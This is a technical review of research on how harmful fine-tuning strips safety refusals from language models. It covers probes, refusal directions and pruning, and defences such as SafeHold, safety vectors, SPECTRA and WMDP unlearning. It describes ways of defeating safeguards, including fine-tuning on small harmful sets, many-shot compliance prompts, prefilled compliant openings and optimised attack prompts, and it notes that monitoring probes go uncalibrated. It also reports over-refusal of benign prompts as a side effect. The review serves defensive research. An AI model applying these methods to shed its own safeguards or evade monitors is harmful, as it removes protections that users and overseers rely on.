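Tian and colleagues added up the probabilities of 22 typical refusal openings to measure how likely each model was to begin a refusal. Across the five models, this total ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 before fine-tuning and from 0.03 to 0.07 after it.

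They then trained probes on three of the models to separate 300 harmful cybersecurity requests from 300 benign ones, using the activation at the prompt's final token. On held-out requests, the probes' AUC curves before and after fine-tuning nearly coincided and stayed above 0.97 in late layers. The same three models complied with 97 to 98% of the requests in one of the harmful test sets.

Nevertheless, the harmfulness direction had rotated by an average of 54.4 degrees, and by 72 degrees in Llama 3.2 3B. Tian and colleagues recomputed the direction in each model from 48 harmful and 48 benign requests.

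Harmful fine-tuning without a defence also appeared to make the models refuse more safe requests, which makes it harder to describe the damage as a simple loss of refusal. XSTest tests for excessive caution, and its safe prompts contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" On average, the models fully refused 4% of these safe prompts before the fine-tuning and 59% after it. If the automated judge classified the replies correctly, the models could still refuse, but they now refused the wrong requests. The replies are worth checking by hand, because training on compliant answers would not normally be expected to increase refusals.

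Tian and colleagues also tracked neurons that had helped distinguish harmful from benign requests, and found that 44 to 55% of them were less active after fine-tuning. They describe this as suppression, but random changes would also lower the activity of about half of them.

Their defence, SafeHold, assumes that the company running the fine-tuning service controls the training process. At every step it adds two terms to the user's loss:

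L = L_user + 0.6 L_opening + L_refusal

Both terms use eight fixed harmful prompts. L_opening is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current and original models' predictions for the first token of the reply. L_refusal trains the model to write a complete standard refusal.

With SafeHold, the probability of opening with a refusal was 0.34 to 0.77, which recovered 63 to 83% of the drop. Average compliance fell to 23%, below the original 52%, so the defence adds new safety training rather than only preserving the old. The harmfulness direction turned by only 20.4 degrees, although the loss function has no term for it. Refusals improved alongside this smaller turn, but the experiment doesn't show that the smaller turn caused the improvement.

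### What a turned direction means for an old probe

Tian and colleagues trained a new probe on each version of the model. A high score shows that some linear classifier can separate the requests in the changed model, but that classifier may not resemble the original one. A monitor built before fine-tuning, or the model's own later layers, may therefore no longer be able to detect the difference.

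The angle gives a first estimate. Suppose the average harmful and harmless activations are a distance D apart in the fine-tuned model, along a direction that has turned by an angle θ. A probe that reads only the original direction sees the gap

D cos θ

For 54.4 degrees the cosine is 0.58, so the old read-out keeps 58% of the gap. With SafeHold it keeps 94%.

How much accuracy the old probe loses depends on how widely scores vary within each group. Suppose, for example, that the original gap is three standard deviations, the scores in each group are normally distributed, and fine-tuning changes neither D nor the spread along the old direction.

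| Turn in the harmfulness direction | Share of the gap that the old direction keeps | AUC of the old read-out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 20.4° (average with SafeHold) | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 54.4° (average without a defence) | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| 72° (Llama 3.2 3B without a defence) | 0.31 | 0.74 |

A turn of 54 degrees would therefore weaken the old probe without making it useless. The two directions are also clearly related, with a cosine of about 0.59, whereas two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

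Measurements with frozen probes suggest that the cosine can underestimate how well a probe transfers. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to each developer's chat version and to a reasoning model distilled from the same base. The safety direction had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.03. In the distilled models, the old probes kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the class separation, whereas the cosine predicted 0.82 to 0.86. This may be because a trained probe need not lie exactly along the difference in means and can put more weight on coordinates that moved less.

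Tsatsos also measured 38 control directions based on labels unrelated to safety. Distillation rotated them by similar amounts, so the movement was not specific to the safety direction. Running the same control on Tian and colleagues' models would show whether harmful fine-tuning rotates the harmfulness direction in particular or disturbs the whole activation space. Their average rotation of 54.4 degrees is well above Tsatsos's range, though the two studies compute the angle differently.

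In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested frozen probes after fine-tuning that, unlike distillation and chat training, aims to remove refusals. They fine-tuned six chat models from four families on 100 harmful examples, until the models almost never refused. Across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run, the frozen probes had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.995.

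The probes' accuracy at the original cut-off was much worse, ranging from 50 to 95%, and in 49 of the 72 cases it was at most 60%. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. For example, suppose harmful requests score between 8 and 12, harmless ones between 0 and 4, and the cut-off is 6. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 7, the order is unchanged and the AUC is still 1, but the probe now classifies every request as harmless.

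Accuracy fell most where the scores had moved furthest. Choosing a new cut-off from benign prompts alone helped in some cases, but accuracy still ranged from 45 to 97%. A monitoring probe therefore needs recalibrating after fine-tuning, even when its AUC is still high.

A shift of this kind might also help explain the lost refusals. If the model's later layers trigger a refusal only when a harmfulness signal passes some level, lowering the signal for all requests could stop refusals without removing the information that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Subtracting the average shift from the fine-tuned model's activations would test this hypothesis.

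### Whether the probes detect harm or wording

A request's wording usually shows whether it is harmful, so a probe can detect some harmfulness in any model that represents the words. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier using only which words each prompt contained, and it reached an AUC of 0.83 to 0.85. The frozen probes beat this in 67 of the 72 cases, so they usually detected more than individual words. But probes on three base models without safety training reached 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for the chat models built from them. Most of the harm recognition that survives harmful fine-tuning was therefore present before safety training.

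*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) also reports that harmfulness is already decodable in base models, and that later training mainly strengthens how late MLP layers contribute to refusal. A high AUC after fine-tuning may therefore show only that the model has kept the representation of the text it learned in pretraining, which is less surprising than a safety mechanism surviving.

XSTest is a harder test because it pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words, such as killing a person instead of a Python process. Tsatsos's probes beat the best text-only classifier on it by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC, even though they had not been trained on those types of prompt. On an independent set, the margin was between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model. The probes therefore detect more than words, but they also flagged 29 to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, so they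 still respond partly to the appearance of harm.

Son and colleagues' results with matched prompts support a similar conclusion. Probes trained and tested on their safety refusals and controls were 82 to 86% accurate. This can't be compared directly with Tian and colleagues' AUC of 0.97, but it shows how much harder the task can become when probes can't rely on topic and phrasing. Repeating Tian and colleagues' test with matched cybersecurity requests, and comparing the results with a text-only classifier, would show whether fine-tuning preserves the distinction between harmful and harmless requests or mainly information about their subject matter.

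### The first words of a reply

The fall in refusal openings fits an older account of why safety training is fragile. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. A model writes each token based on the ones before it, so a reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. If further training changes the opening, little in the later tokens returns the model to refusing. Qi and colleagues therefore proposed a fine-tuning method that keeps the predictions for early tokens close to those of the original model.

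Safety training suppresses unsafe replies most strongly in their opening tokens, but it also affects later ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly safety training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe replies. Between tokens 20 and 100, standard DPO still suppressed tokens by an average of 3.3 on the paper's scale. Training in stages raised the average to 9.0 and made the models more resistant to attacks that supply the start of a compliant reply.

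Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder on a different set of harmful examples, about cybersecurity, and tested it on 110 harmful requests. In 83 cases the reply began as a refusal and then became harmful, a failure that the reply's opening doesn't explain. This happened in 22 of the 32 cases where the model had assigned a probability above 0.9 to opening with a refusal.

Their tests of SafeHold's parts lead to the same conclusion. The table gives average compliance with harmful requests across five models and three test sets.

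| Training | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Original models, before fine-tuning | 52% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, no defence | 95% |
| Preserve predictions for the first token | 72% |
| Preserve those predictions and train the first word of a refusal | 62% |
| Train the complete refusal only | 43% |
| SafeHold: preserve the predictions and train the complete refusal | 23% |

Protecting only the opening of a refusal leaves most of the damage from fine-tuning. Training the complete refusal works better, but that also includes the first word, so the comparison does not show that the opening is unimportant. In these experiments, safe behaviour depends on both starting a refusal and continuing it.

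A model that has begun a harmful reply still seems to have the information it needs to stop. Chua and colleagues found a harmfulness signal while models were writing harmful replies. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that when the template tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn are inserted partway through a reply, the signal is much clearer at those tokens than at the reply's ordinary tokens. Harmful and harmless replies also became easier to separate at the inserted tokens as the reply went on. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusals depend on template tokens, and it may help explain why a model seldom switches to refusing once it has begun to comply.

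### Testing whether the model uses the signal

A probe can detect harmful prompts even in a fine-tuned model that has little or no working mechanism for refusing them. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examined Codestral-Mamba 7B, a lightly safety-trained code model whose architecture doesn't rely on attention. A linear probe separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUC of 1.00, but the model rarely refused. Strengthening its refusal direction never produced a refusal, because the text became incoherent first.

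Cross-model activation patching provides more direct evidence about that link. Lee and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the original model's, for the prompt and every token of the reply. Refusals returned abruptly once the replaced layer was late enough in the network, at layer 15 of 32 in one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. Substituting activations from a harmless prompt had almost no effect, so the refusals weren't simply caused by disrupting the model.

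The later layers of these models could therefore still produce refusals when they received suitable activations. But the experiment replaces the whole activation, including any decision to refuse that the original model has already made, so it doesn't show that the later layers respond to harmfulness itself.

The depth at which patching restores refusals can change with the layers being trained, so it doesn't mark a fixed location for the damage. When Lee and colleagues repeated the training on Llama with layers 0 to 17 frozen, refusals still fell to between 0 and 1%, but patching now restored them only at layers 27 and 28. Freezing those early layers protected refusals when training used 10 or fewer harmful examples, but the protection had collapsed at 25. Training can evidently interrupt the path to refusal in several places, which also makes it hard to choose which weights to protect or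 repair.

A narrower intervention would change only the harmfulness component at the last instruction token of the fine-tuned model, leaving the template tokens unchanged. Zhao and colleagues' question about harm could then measure the effect. If pushing a harmless request's representation along the harmfulness direction still changes the answer to "certainly", the model can use the signal to judge harm, even if it no longer refuses. If the same push also restores refusals, the link between the signal and refusal has survived, and the signal was merely too weak to activate it. Removing the component from harmful requests would test whether the model's ordinary judgement depends on it.

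## Where safety behaviour sits in the weights, and whether it can be moved

Activations show how a model handles a particular text, but fine-tuning changes the weights. If refusals depended on a small, separate group of weights, developers could freeze that group during fine-tuning or copy it back afterwards. Some pruning experiments suggest that such groups exist, while experiments on fine-tuning updates suggest that safety behaviour is mixed in with everything else a model learns.

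### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

Researchers prune a model by setting chosen weights to zero and seeing what it can no longer do. In 2024, Boyi Wei and colleagues used pruning to find that safety depended on less than 3% of the weights. Removing those weights weakened the model's safety, but freezing them during fine-tuning did not preserve it. Fine-tuning can evidently undo refusals by changing other weights, much as it did when Lee and colleagues froze the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

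Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that a model needs to write a harmful answer once it no longer refuses. They scored each weight W on a set of harmful answers:

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

L is the model's average loss on those answers, −log p(answer | request). Setting W to zero changes the loss by about −I(W), so a negative score means the weight helps produce the answers. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, and removing it would raise the loss by about 0.1.

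The harmful answers came from a copy of each model with its refusals suppressed. Orgad and colleagues also scored the weights by how much they mattered for ordinary instructions, and did not prune the highest-scoring ones. They pruned between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights, which is about 40,000 to 80,000 of the 8 billion in Llama 3.1 8B.

Pruned models refuse more often, which would lower their harmfulness scores even if they could still write harmful answers. The researchers therefore also tested them with refusals suppressed and the opening of a compliant answer supplied. The table gives harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest reduction achieved while losing at most five percentage points of accuracy on TriviaQA.

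| Model | Training after pretraining | Harmfulness before pruning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions and safety | 0.79 | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Instructions and safety | 0.64 | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Instructions and safety | 0.66 | 90.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Instructions, no explicit safety training | 0.66 | 12.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.60 | 38.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 0.64 | 83.1% |
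| OLMo 3 7B | The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 72.8% |

The effect depended on which weights were pruned. Pruning random weights of similar size from the same matrices had almost no effect, and pruning the next-highest-scoring group reduced harmfulness less than pruning the top group. The method could not isolate factual knowledge, because pruning the weights most important for trivia answers lowered both factual accuracy and harmful answering.

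Pruning weights chosen using only malware requests also substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had removed requests that fitted more than one of these categories. They conclude that different kinds of harmful answer depend on shared weights, and that safety training makes these weights easier to separate from the rest.

The OLMo results fit this conclusion, since the reduction more than doubles after DPO. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show whether DPO itself or the additional training caused the larger reduction. Leftover refusals could also explain part of the effect. One pruned Llama model answered a harmful request by repeating a garbled refusal, even though its refusals had supposedly been suppressed.

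The pruned weights are few, but they are not all in one place. Pruning refusal weights in only five to seven consecutive layers suppressed refusals about as well as pruning them throughout the network. Pruning so few layers did not work for harmful answers. When pruning was limited to a quarter of Llama's layers at a time, harmfulness never fell below 0.61, compared with 0.67 for the unpruned model. In the Qwen models, pruning within a continuous half of the network was never enough to suppress harmful answers.

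### What the pruned models could still do

A model that can't write a harmful answer may still be able to explain why a request is harmful. Orgad and colleagues tested this on the same pruned models. For every row except the last, they supplied a short opening to keep refusals from hiding the result.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen2.5 14B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
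| Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Benign requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Refusals to explain the harm | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

The models lost much more of their ability to produce harm than of their ability to explain it, so the two abilities depend on partly different weights. But the ability to explain harm was also impaired. The pruned Llama classified nearly a third of benign requests as harmful. Both models still contain the explanations, but they refused almost every request for one unless the opening was supplied.

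Pruning also made the models more cautious on harmless subjects. Llama refused 2% of benign questions about financial advice before pruning and 70% afterwards. The Qwen models still answered most of these questions, but often began their answers with an apology.

The more aggressive of two pruning methods used to suppress refusals also damaged Qwen's explanations of why requests were harmful. The explanations were still fluent, but the reasons they gave were often wrong. For example, Qwen objected to a request about pirating software because the term "pirate software" was ambiguous.

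Orgad and colleagues found little overlap between the sets of weights they pruned for answering, refusing, explaining and detecting harm. For any two sets, the shared weights made up less than 3.3% of the weights in either. This is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it looks, because two random sets this sparse would share only about 0.0005%. Even a 1% overlap would be 2,000 times the amount expected by chance.

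Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers. Thirty examples could hardly have supplied the knowledge needed for all the test requests, so the models must have kept much of that knowledge after pruning. But the recovery was incomplete, and some answers looked like harmful instructions but lacked usable detail.

Pruned Llama could also start giving harmful answers again without further changes to its weights. When the prompt contained 16 examples of compliance with harmful requests, it scored 0.25 for harmfulness, compared with 0.22 for the unpruned model. With four examples, it scored 0.004. The pruned Qwen models stayed below 0.05 regardless of the number of examples. Pruning therefore blocked Llama's usual route to harmful answers but left at least one other open.

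### Projecting a fine-tuning update

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) looks for safety in directions of weight space instead of individual weights. Several published defences assume that such directions exist. Some keep only the part of a fine-tuning update that lies along them, while others remove that part.

To find candidate directions, the researchers subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version:

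Δ_A = W_A − W_0

A singular value decomposition of each matrix in Δ_A sorts its directions by how much alignment changed them. With the first k directions as the columns of U, the projection P = UUᵀ splits a later fine-tuning update Δ_T into two parts:

inside the subspace: P Δ_T  and  outside it: (I − P) Δ_T

For example, suppose alignment mainly changed the first row of a two-by-two matrix, so that U is the column (1, 0). An update of [[3, 1], [2, 4]] splits into [[3, 1], [0, 0]] inside the subspace and [[0, 0], [2, 4]] outside it. The squared entries sum to 10 inside and 20 outside, so the inside part contains a third of the update's energy. Adding only one part to the aligned weights shows what that part does.

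Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned five aligned models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, once on 20,000 mathematics problems and once on 4,000 harmful examples. They then kept only the part of each update inside the alignment subspace, or inside a random subspace of the same size. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics for the models trained on mathematics, then harmfulness scores from 1 to 5 for the models trained on harmful examples.

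| Model | Before fine-tuning | Full update | Half of directions, alignment | Half of directions, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 / 2.80 | 0.36 / 4.07 | 0.25 / 3.51 | 0.22 / 3.34 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.47 / 1.55 | 0.61 / 2.09 | 0.55 / 1.92 | 0.53 / 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61 / 1.47 | 0.72 / 2.16 | 0.65 / 1.81 | 0.64 / 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 / 1.30 | 0.81 / 2.12 | 0.76 / 1.66 | 0.75 / 1.48 |
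| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 / 1.74 | 0.30 / 3.41 | 0.26 / 2.61 | 0.25 / 2.15 |

Each subspace held a share of the update's energy proportional to its size, whether the training was useful or harmful. But the alignment directions affected both mathematical and harmful behaviour more than random directions did, so Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that they matter for learning in general and not specifically for safety.

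Their figures are consistent with a weaker form of specificity. On average, the alignment directions preserved 47% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 35% for random directions, and 54% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 30%. The alignment directions' advantage was larger for harm than for mathematics in all five models, though only barely in Llama 3.2 1B. Rounding makes the mathematics percentages imprecise, so this is only weak evidence that harmful changes are slightly more concentrated in the alignment directions than gains in mathematics are.

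The next experiment used a training set of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. If the alignment directions carried the effect of the harmful examples, removing them should have reduced harmfulness without much loss of mathematical skill. Ponkshe and colleagues report that harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together.

The published scores for this experiment rise with the share of directions used, as expected if the table shows the part of the change that was kept, not the part removed. On that reading, the results for a quarter of the directions show no consistent pattern across models. The alignment directions held more of the harmful change than random directions did in the two larger Qwen models, but more of the useful change in the two smallest models. A defence that removed these directions would therefore have different effects in different models.

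### Comparing subspaces directly

A safety subspace might also exist somewhere other than in the main directions of Δ_A. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the main directions of different updates with each other. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the main directions of two updates, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀ Q₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 1 if the smaller set of directions lies entirely within the other, and 0 if the two are orthogonal. All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, and the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. If there were a shared safety subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, because they change safety in opposite ways.

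This result could be due to how the models were trained. Both fine-tuning updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, while the alignment update came from the developer's much longer training of the base model. Updates from two short training runs with the same starting point may share directions regardless of the task. A third run on an unrelated task, such as translation, would provide a baseline for this overlap.

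To isolate safety from the rest of alignment, the researchers also trained some base models only on safe answers. In these models, the safety update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful update, a result that the difference in training runs explains less well. But this training produced little safety to locate. It lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the developer's aligned version. A further test using Llama 3.2 1B, trained with DPO on a safety dataset, led to the same conclusions as the main experiments.

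Their last experiment applied the overlap measure to activations. They ran three models on 5,000 mathematics prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful collections, and compared the main directions of the resulting activations. The directions for the two harmful collections did not always overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics.

A model can still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones when overlap of this kind is high. Suppose harmful prompts have activations (1, x) and harmless ones (−1, x), where x varies between −10 and 10 in both groups. The main direction for both groups is the second coordinate, so their overlap is 1, but the first coordinate still separates them without error. The result is therefore compatible with the accurate probes that Tian and colleagues found after harmful fine-tuning.

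### Whether the two findings conflict

A behaviour can depend on a few weights without depending on a few directions. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with ones along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has only 0.02% nonzero entries, but together they cover all 4,096 directions. In a matrix of all ones, every entry is nonzero, but together they cover only one direction. Orgad and colleagues pruned an average of only 180 to 360 weights per matrix in Llama, and nothing in their method required those weights to share a direction. The projections that Ponkshe and colleagues used could easily mix these weights with thousands of others.

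The experiments also concern different behaviour. Pruning shows which weights an existing model needs to write a harmful answer, while projection shows which parts of a new update teach mathematics or harm. A model might need particular weights for a behaviour and still be able to learn it through others, as happened when fine-tuning restored Orgad and colleagues' pruned models.

Model size may account for some of the disagreement. Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful answers from general ability in Qwen2.5 1.5B, and could do so in the 7B version only with significant drawbacks. Separation worked best in the 14B and 32B versions. Ponkshe and colleagues tested models only up to 7 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for larger ones. Applying both methods to the same 14B or 32B model would test this explanation.

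Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering can control refusals in a given model, but they reject the stronger claim that a stable set of directions contains only safety, even after further training. The pruning results don't establish that claim either, because they identify weights that matter in one version of a model and don't show that protecting those weights would keep the next version safe.

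### Adding a safety vector

Moving a behaviour through the weights tests what the receiving model has kept. The less a method copies, the more the receiving model has to provide. The largest transfer in common use is a task vector, the difference that a training run makes to every weight in a model:

τ = θ_after − θ_before

Adding this difference to another model with the same architecture and a common origin can pass on part of what the training taught. A safety vector is the difference between an aligned model and an unaligned one. To repair a fine-tuned model, one adds a multiple of it:

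θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + λ (θ_aligned − θ_unaligned)

Suppose a model has two weights, one for medicine and one for refusals. The unaligned version is (1, 1) and the aligned version is (1, 3), so the safety vector, which is the difference between them, is (0, 2). If medical fine-tuning moves the aligned model to (4, 2), adding half of the safety vector gives (4, 3), which restores refusals without affecting medicine. If alignment had also lowered the first weight by 1, the same repair would give (3.5, 3) and lose some medical skill.

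Bhardwaj, Do and Poria used this method in 2024 to recover safe behaviour in fine-tuned models. Its side effects depend on what else the vector contains. Ponkshe and colleagues found that alignment lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's harmfulness score from 3.27 to 1.55 but also raised its mathematics accuracy from 21% to 47%. The difference between the model's weights before and after alignment therefore reflects improvement in mathematics as well as safety. Subtracting an unaligned model that differs from the aligned one mainly in its willingness to comply would give a narrower vector, but Ponkshe and colleagues' overlap results suggest that even this could disturb other skills.

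Restoring refusals by adding a safety vector is weak evidence of what the fine-tuned model had kept. The vector changes every weight that alignment changed, so it could either rebuild a lost refusal mechanism or strengthen a surviving one. Adding only the part of the vector for a few layers would be more informative. Orgad and colleagues could suppress refusals through five to seven layers, so a natural test would be whether the safety vector for those layers alone restores them.

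### Copying modules and adapters

One can also replace selected weight matrices with those of another model instead of adding a difference. In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) did this between Phi-3 mini and its update, Phi-3.5 mini, whose matrices have the same names and shapes. They ran both models on mathematics problems and compared the average size of each matrix's outputs. They then picked the 8 to 128 matrices that differed most on this measure and copied them from the better model into the weaker one, without further training.

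They repeated the test with different limits on the length of the answer, and chose the better and weaker model separately for each limit.

| Maximum length in tokens | Weaker model | Better model | Weaker model after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 16% | 20% | 20% |
| 128 | 16% | 30% | 26% |
| 256 | 34% | 34% | 36% |
| 512 | 36% | 40% | 40% |

These gains are too small to show that a mathematical skill moved. The test had only 50 questions, so the doubling at 32 tokens was from three correct answers to six, and the better model got only four right. The published figures are also from the best of five transplant sizes, chosen on the same 50 questions. At the shorter token limits, a model could improve just by reaching its answer sooner, since the prompt asked for step-by-step solutions.

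The result shows that the receiving model can still function with some matrices from another model. Large differences between the two models' internal coordinates would probably have ruined the answers. Yoon and colleagues did not test refusals. Using their method to copy attention and MLP matrices from an aligned model into one that no longer refuses would show whether the surrounding layers can still support refusals.

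A LoRA adapter is also a task vector, so one can add it directly to another model with the same shape, but its matrices don't fit a model with a different shape. Command-V, which Sudakov and colleagues compared with MATCHA, avoids this problem by using its maps between layers to transfer the adapter's effect on activations. A successful transfer suggests that the receiving model's later layers can act on the translated change, but such a transfer needs the same controls as a transferred steering vector.

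### Writing the refusal direction into the weights

The smallest of these transfers uses a single direction. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, take the refusal direction r from an aligned model and build it into the weights of a version fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. Their method, SPECTRA, changes the matrices that write the outputs of attention and the MLP to the residual stream:

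W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

Here α sets the strength. Π is a projection onto the main directions of the matrix's outputs on harmful prompts, found by singular value decomposition. If the matrix originally produced the output h, it now produces

h′ = h + α (r·Πh) r

Unlike ordinary steering, the change therefore pushes the activation along r by an amount that depends on the input.

A simpler version without Π can only amplify the layer's existing output along the refusal direction. Suppose r is (0, 10), α is 0.015, and a harmful request produces the output (3, 0.4). The update adds 0.015 × 4 × (0, 10) = (0, 0.6), which gives (3, 1). If fine-tuning had reduced the second coordinate to zero, the update would add nothing. If the coordinate were negative, the update would push the model further away from refusing.

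Chhabra and colleagues argue that Π makes the full method act mainly on harmful requests, because harmless ones should produce little output in the same directions. Ponkshe and colleagues' activation results cast doubt on this, since harmful and harmless prompts shared many of their main directions. The selectivity may instead come from r, which separates harmful from harmless prompts by construction. Either way, Chhabra and colleagues report better refusals across their fine-tuned models, with a negligible increase in refusals of harmless requests.

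They used the simpler version to choose which direction to add and where to add it, and tested it on a medical version of Llama 2 7B. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Direction added at the fine-tuned model's refusal layer | Plain harmful requests | Altered sampling, with chat template | Altered sampling, no chat template | Optimised attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
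| None | 0 | 1.4 | 18.4 | 31 |
| From the aligned model | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 | 4 |
| From the fine-tuned model | 0 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 25 |

The aligned model's direction gave much better protection against optimised prompts than the fine-tuned model's direction. This suggests that the older direction still has a role after fine-tuning. However, Chhabra and colleagues measured the two directions at different tokens of the prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

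The medical model also had little refusal behaviour to recover, since it already refused every plain harmful request. These results are evidence that strengthening an existing refusal signal makes it harder to bypass, but they don't show that the method can restore refusals that have disappeared.

A better test would use models that comply with nearly every request after harmful fine-tuning. If the simpler version of SPECTRA restored their refusals, their layers must still have been writing a weak signal along the old direction. If it failed, fine-tuning may have removed that signal, since Lee and colleagues' patching experiments suggest that the later layers of such models can still produce refusals.

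## Whether dangerous knowledge is removed or only suppressed

Restoring a model's refusals leaves its dangerous knowledge in place. Unlearning is training meant to remove that knowledge, so that nobody can recover it by getting past the refusals. It is hard to tell whether unlearning has worked, because a model can fail to answer a question for several reasons. It may have learned to refuse such questions while the facts stay in its weights. Training may instead have disrupted its ability to retrieve the fact, so that it guesses or writes nonsense even when it doesn't refuse. Or the weights may not contain the fact at all. If the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model to answer, so protection lasts only if the fact is absent.

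### Unlearning by misdirecting activations

Much of this research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its first version has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions cover precursors and components of dangerous knowledge rather than the most dangerous facts, which would help attackers if published. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that were more sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

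The same paper introduced an unlearning method whose later form is called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It uses a forget set of texts on the dangerous subject and a retain set of ordinary text. The researcher picks a layer and keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. Write h_old(x) for the frozen copy's activation at that layer on text x, and h_new(x) for the activation in the model being trained. RMU also needs a random direction u, which stays fixed throughout training. The loss has two parts:

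L_forget = average over forget texts of ‖h_new(x) − c u‖²

L_retain = average over retain texts of ‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖²

L = L_forget + α L_retain

The number c sets how far to push the activations on dangerous text, and α sets how strongly to preserve the activations on other text. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). Two dangerous questions with different answers have activations (2, 1) and (1, 3), which contribute 65 and 50 to the forget loss. Training moves both activations towards (6, 8), and the closer they get, the less information later layers have to distinguish the questions. An ordinary question's activation of (3, 0) should stay the same.

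The first version of the method, called CUT, used the target h_old(x) + c r instead of c u. To get r, Li and colleagues told the model that it was a novice at a subject, then that it was an expert, and subtracted the expert activation from the novice activation. They changed only the weights of the chosen layer and the two layers before it. The table gives CUT's results in percent, where guessing would score 25. MMLU is a general test covering 57 subjects.

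| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | WMDP cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 65.5 / 29.3 | 42.9 / 24.9 | 58.5 / 57.0 |
| Yi 34B | 76.3 / 30.9 | 45.8 / 29.2 | 72.9 / 69.0 |

Zephyr's overall MMLU score dropped only slightly, but its scores in the neighbouring subjects of introductory virology and computer security fell sharply, so the method also suppressed knowledge that it should have kept.

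### What low scores and failed probes leave open

A model that lacks the facts would be expected to score near 25%, but so would a model that still stores them and can no longer retrieve them. Li and colleagues take the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer, so the model can't avoid a question by writing a refusal. This scoring can still miss facts that the model stores but can't retrieve.

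A score above 25% is ambiguous too. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, well above Zephyr's score after unlearning. CUT may therefore have disrupted test-taking shortcuts as well as knowledge.

Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by training linear probes on half of the questions and testing them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, which the researchers took as evidence that CUT had not merely hidden the information. They also tried automatically optimised attack prompts on one question from each subject. The prompts got the answer from the original Yi model in fewer than 50 optimisation steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

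Probes are a poor test of whether knowledge has been removed because they read activations, while the facts are stored in the weights. If training maps all dangerous questions to nearly the same activation, a probe can recover little from it, even if the later layers could still answer given an undisturbed activation. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that probes fail on RMU models even though jailbreaks can still extract answers from them.

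CUT's loss function also suggests disruption. The loss is lowest when every activation on dangerous text shifts by the same average vector. Such a shift would not change the accuracy of a newly trained probe, so the probes' failure suggests that training scrambled the activations instead.

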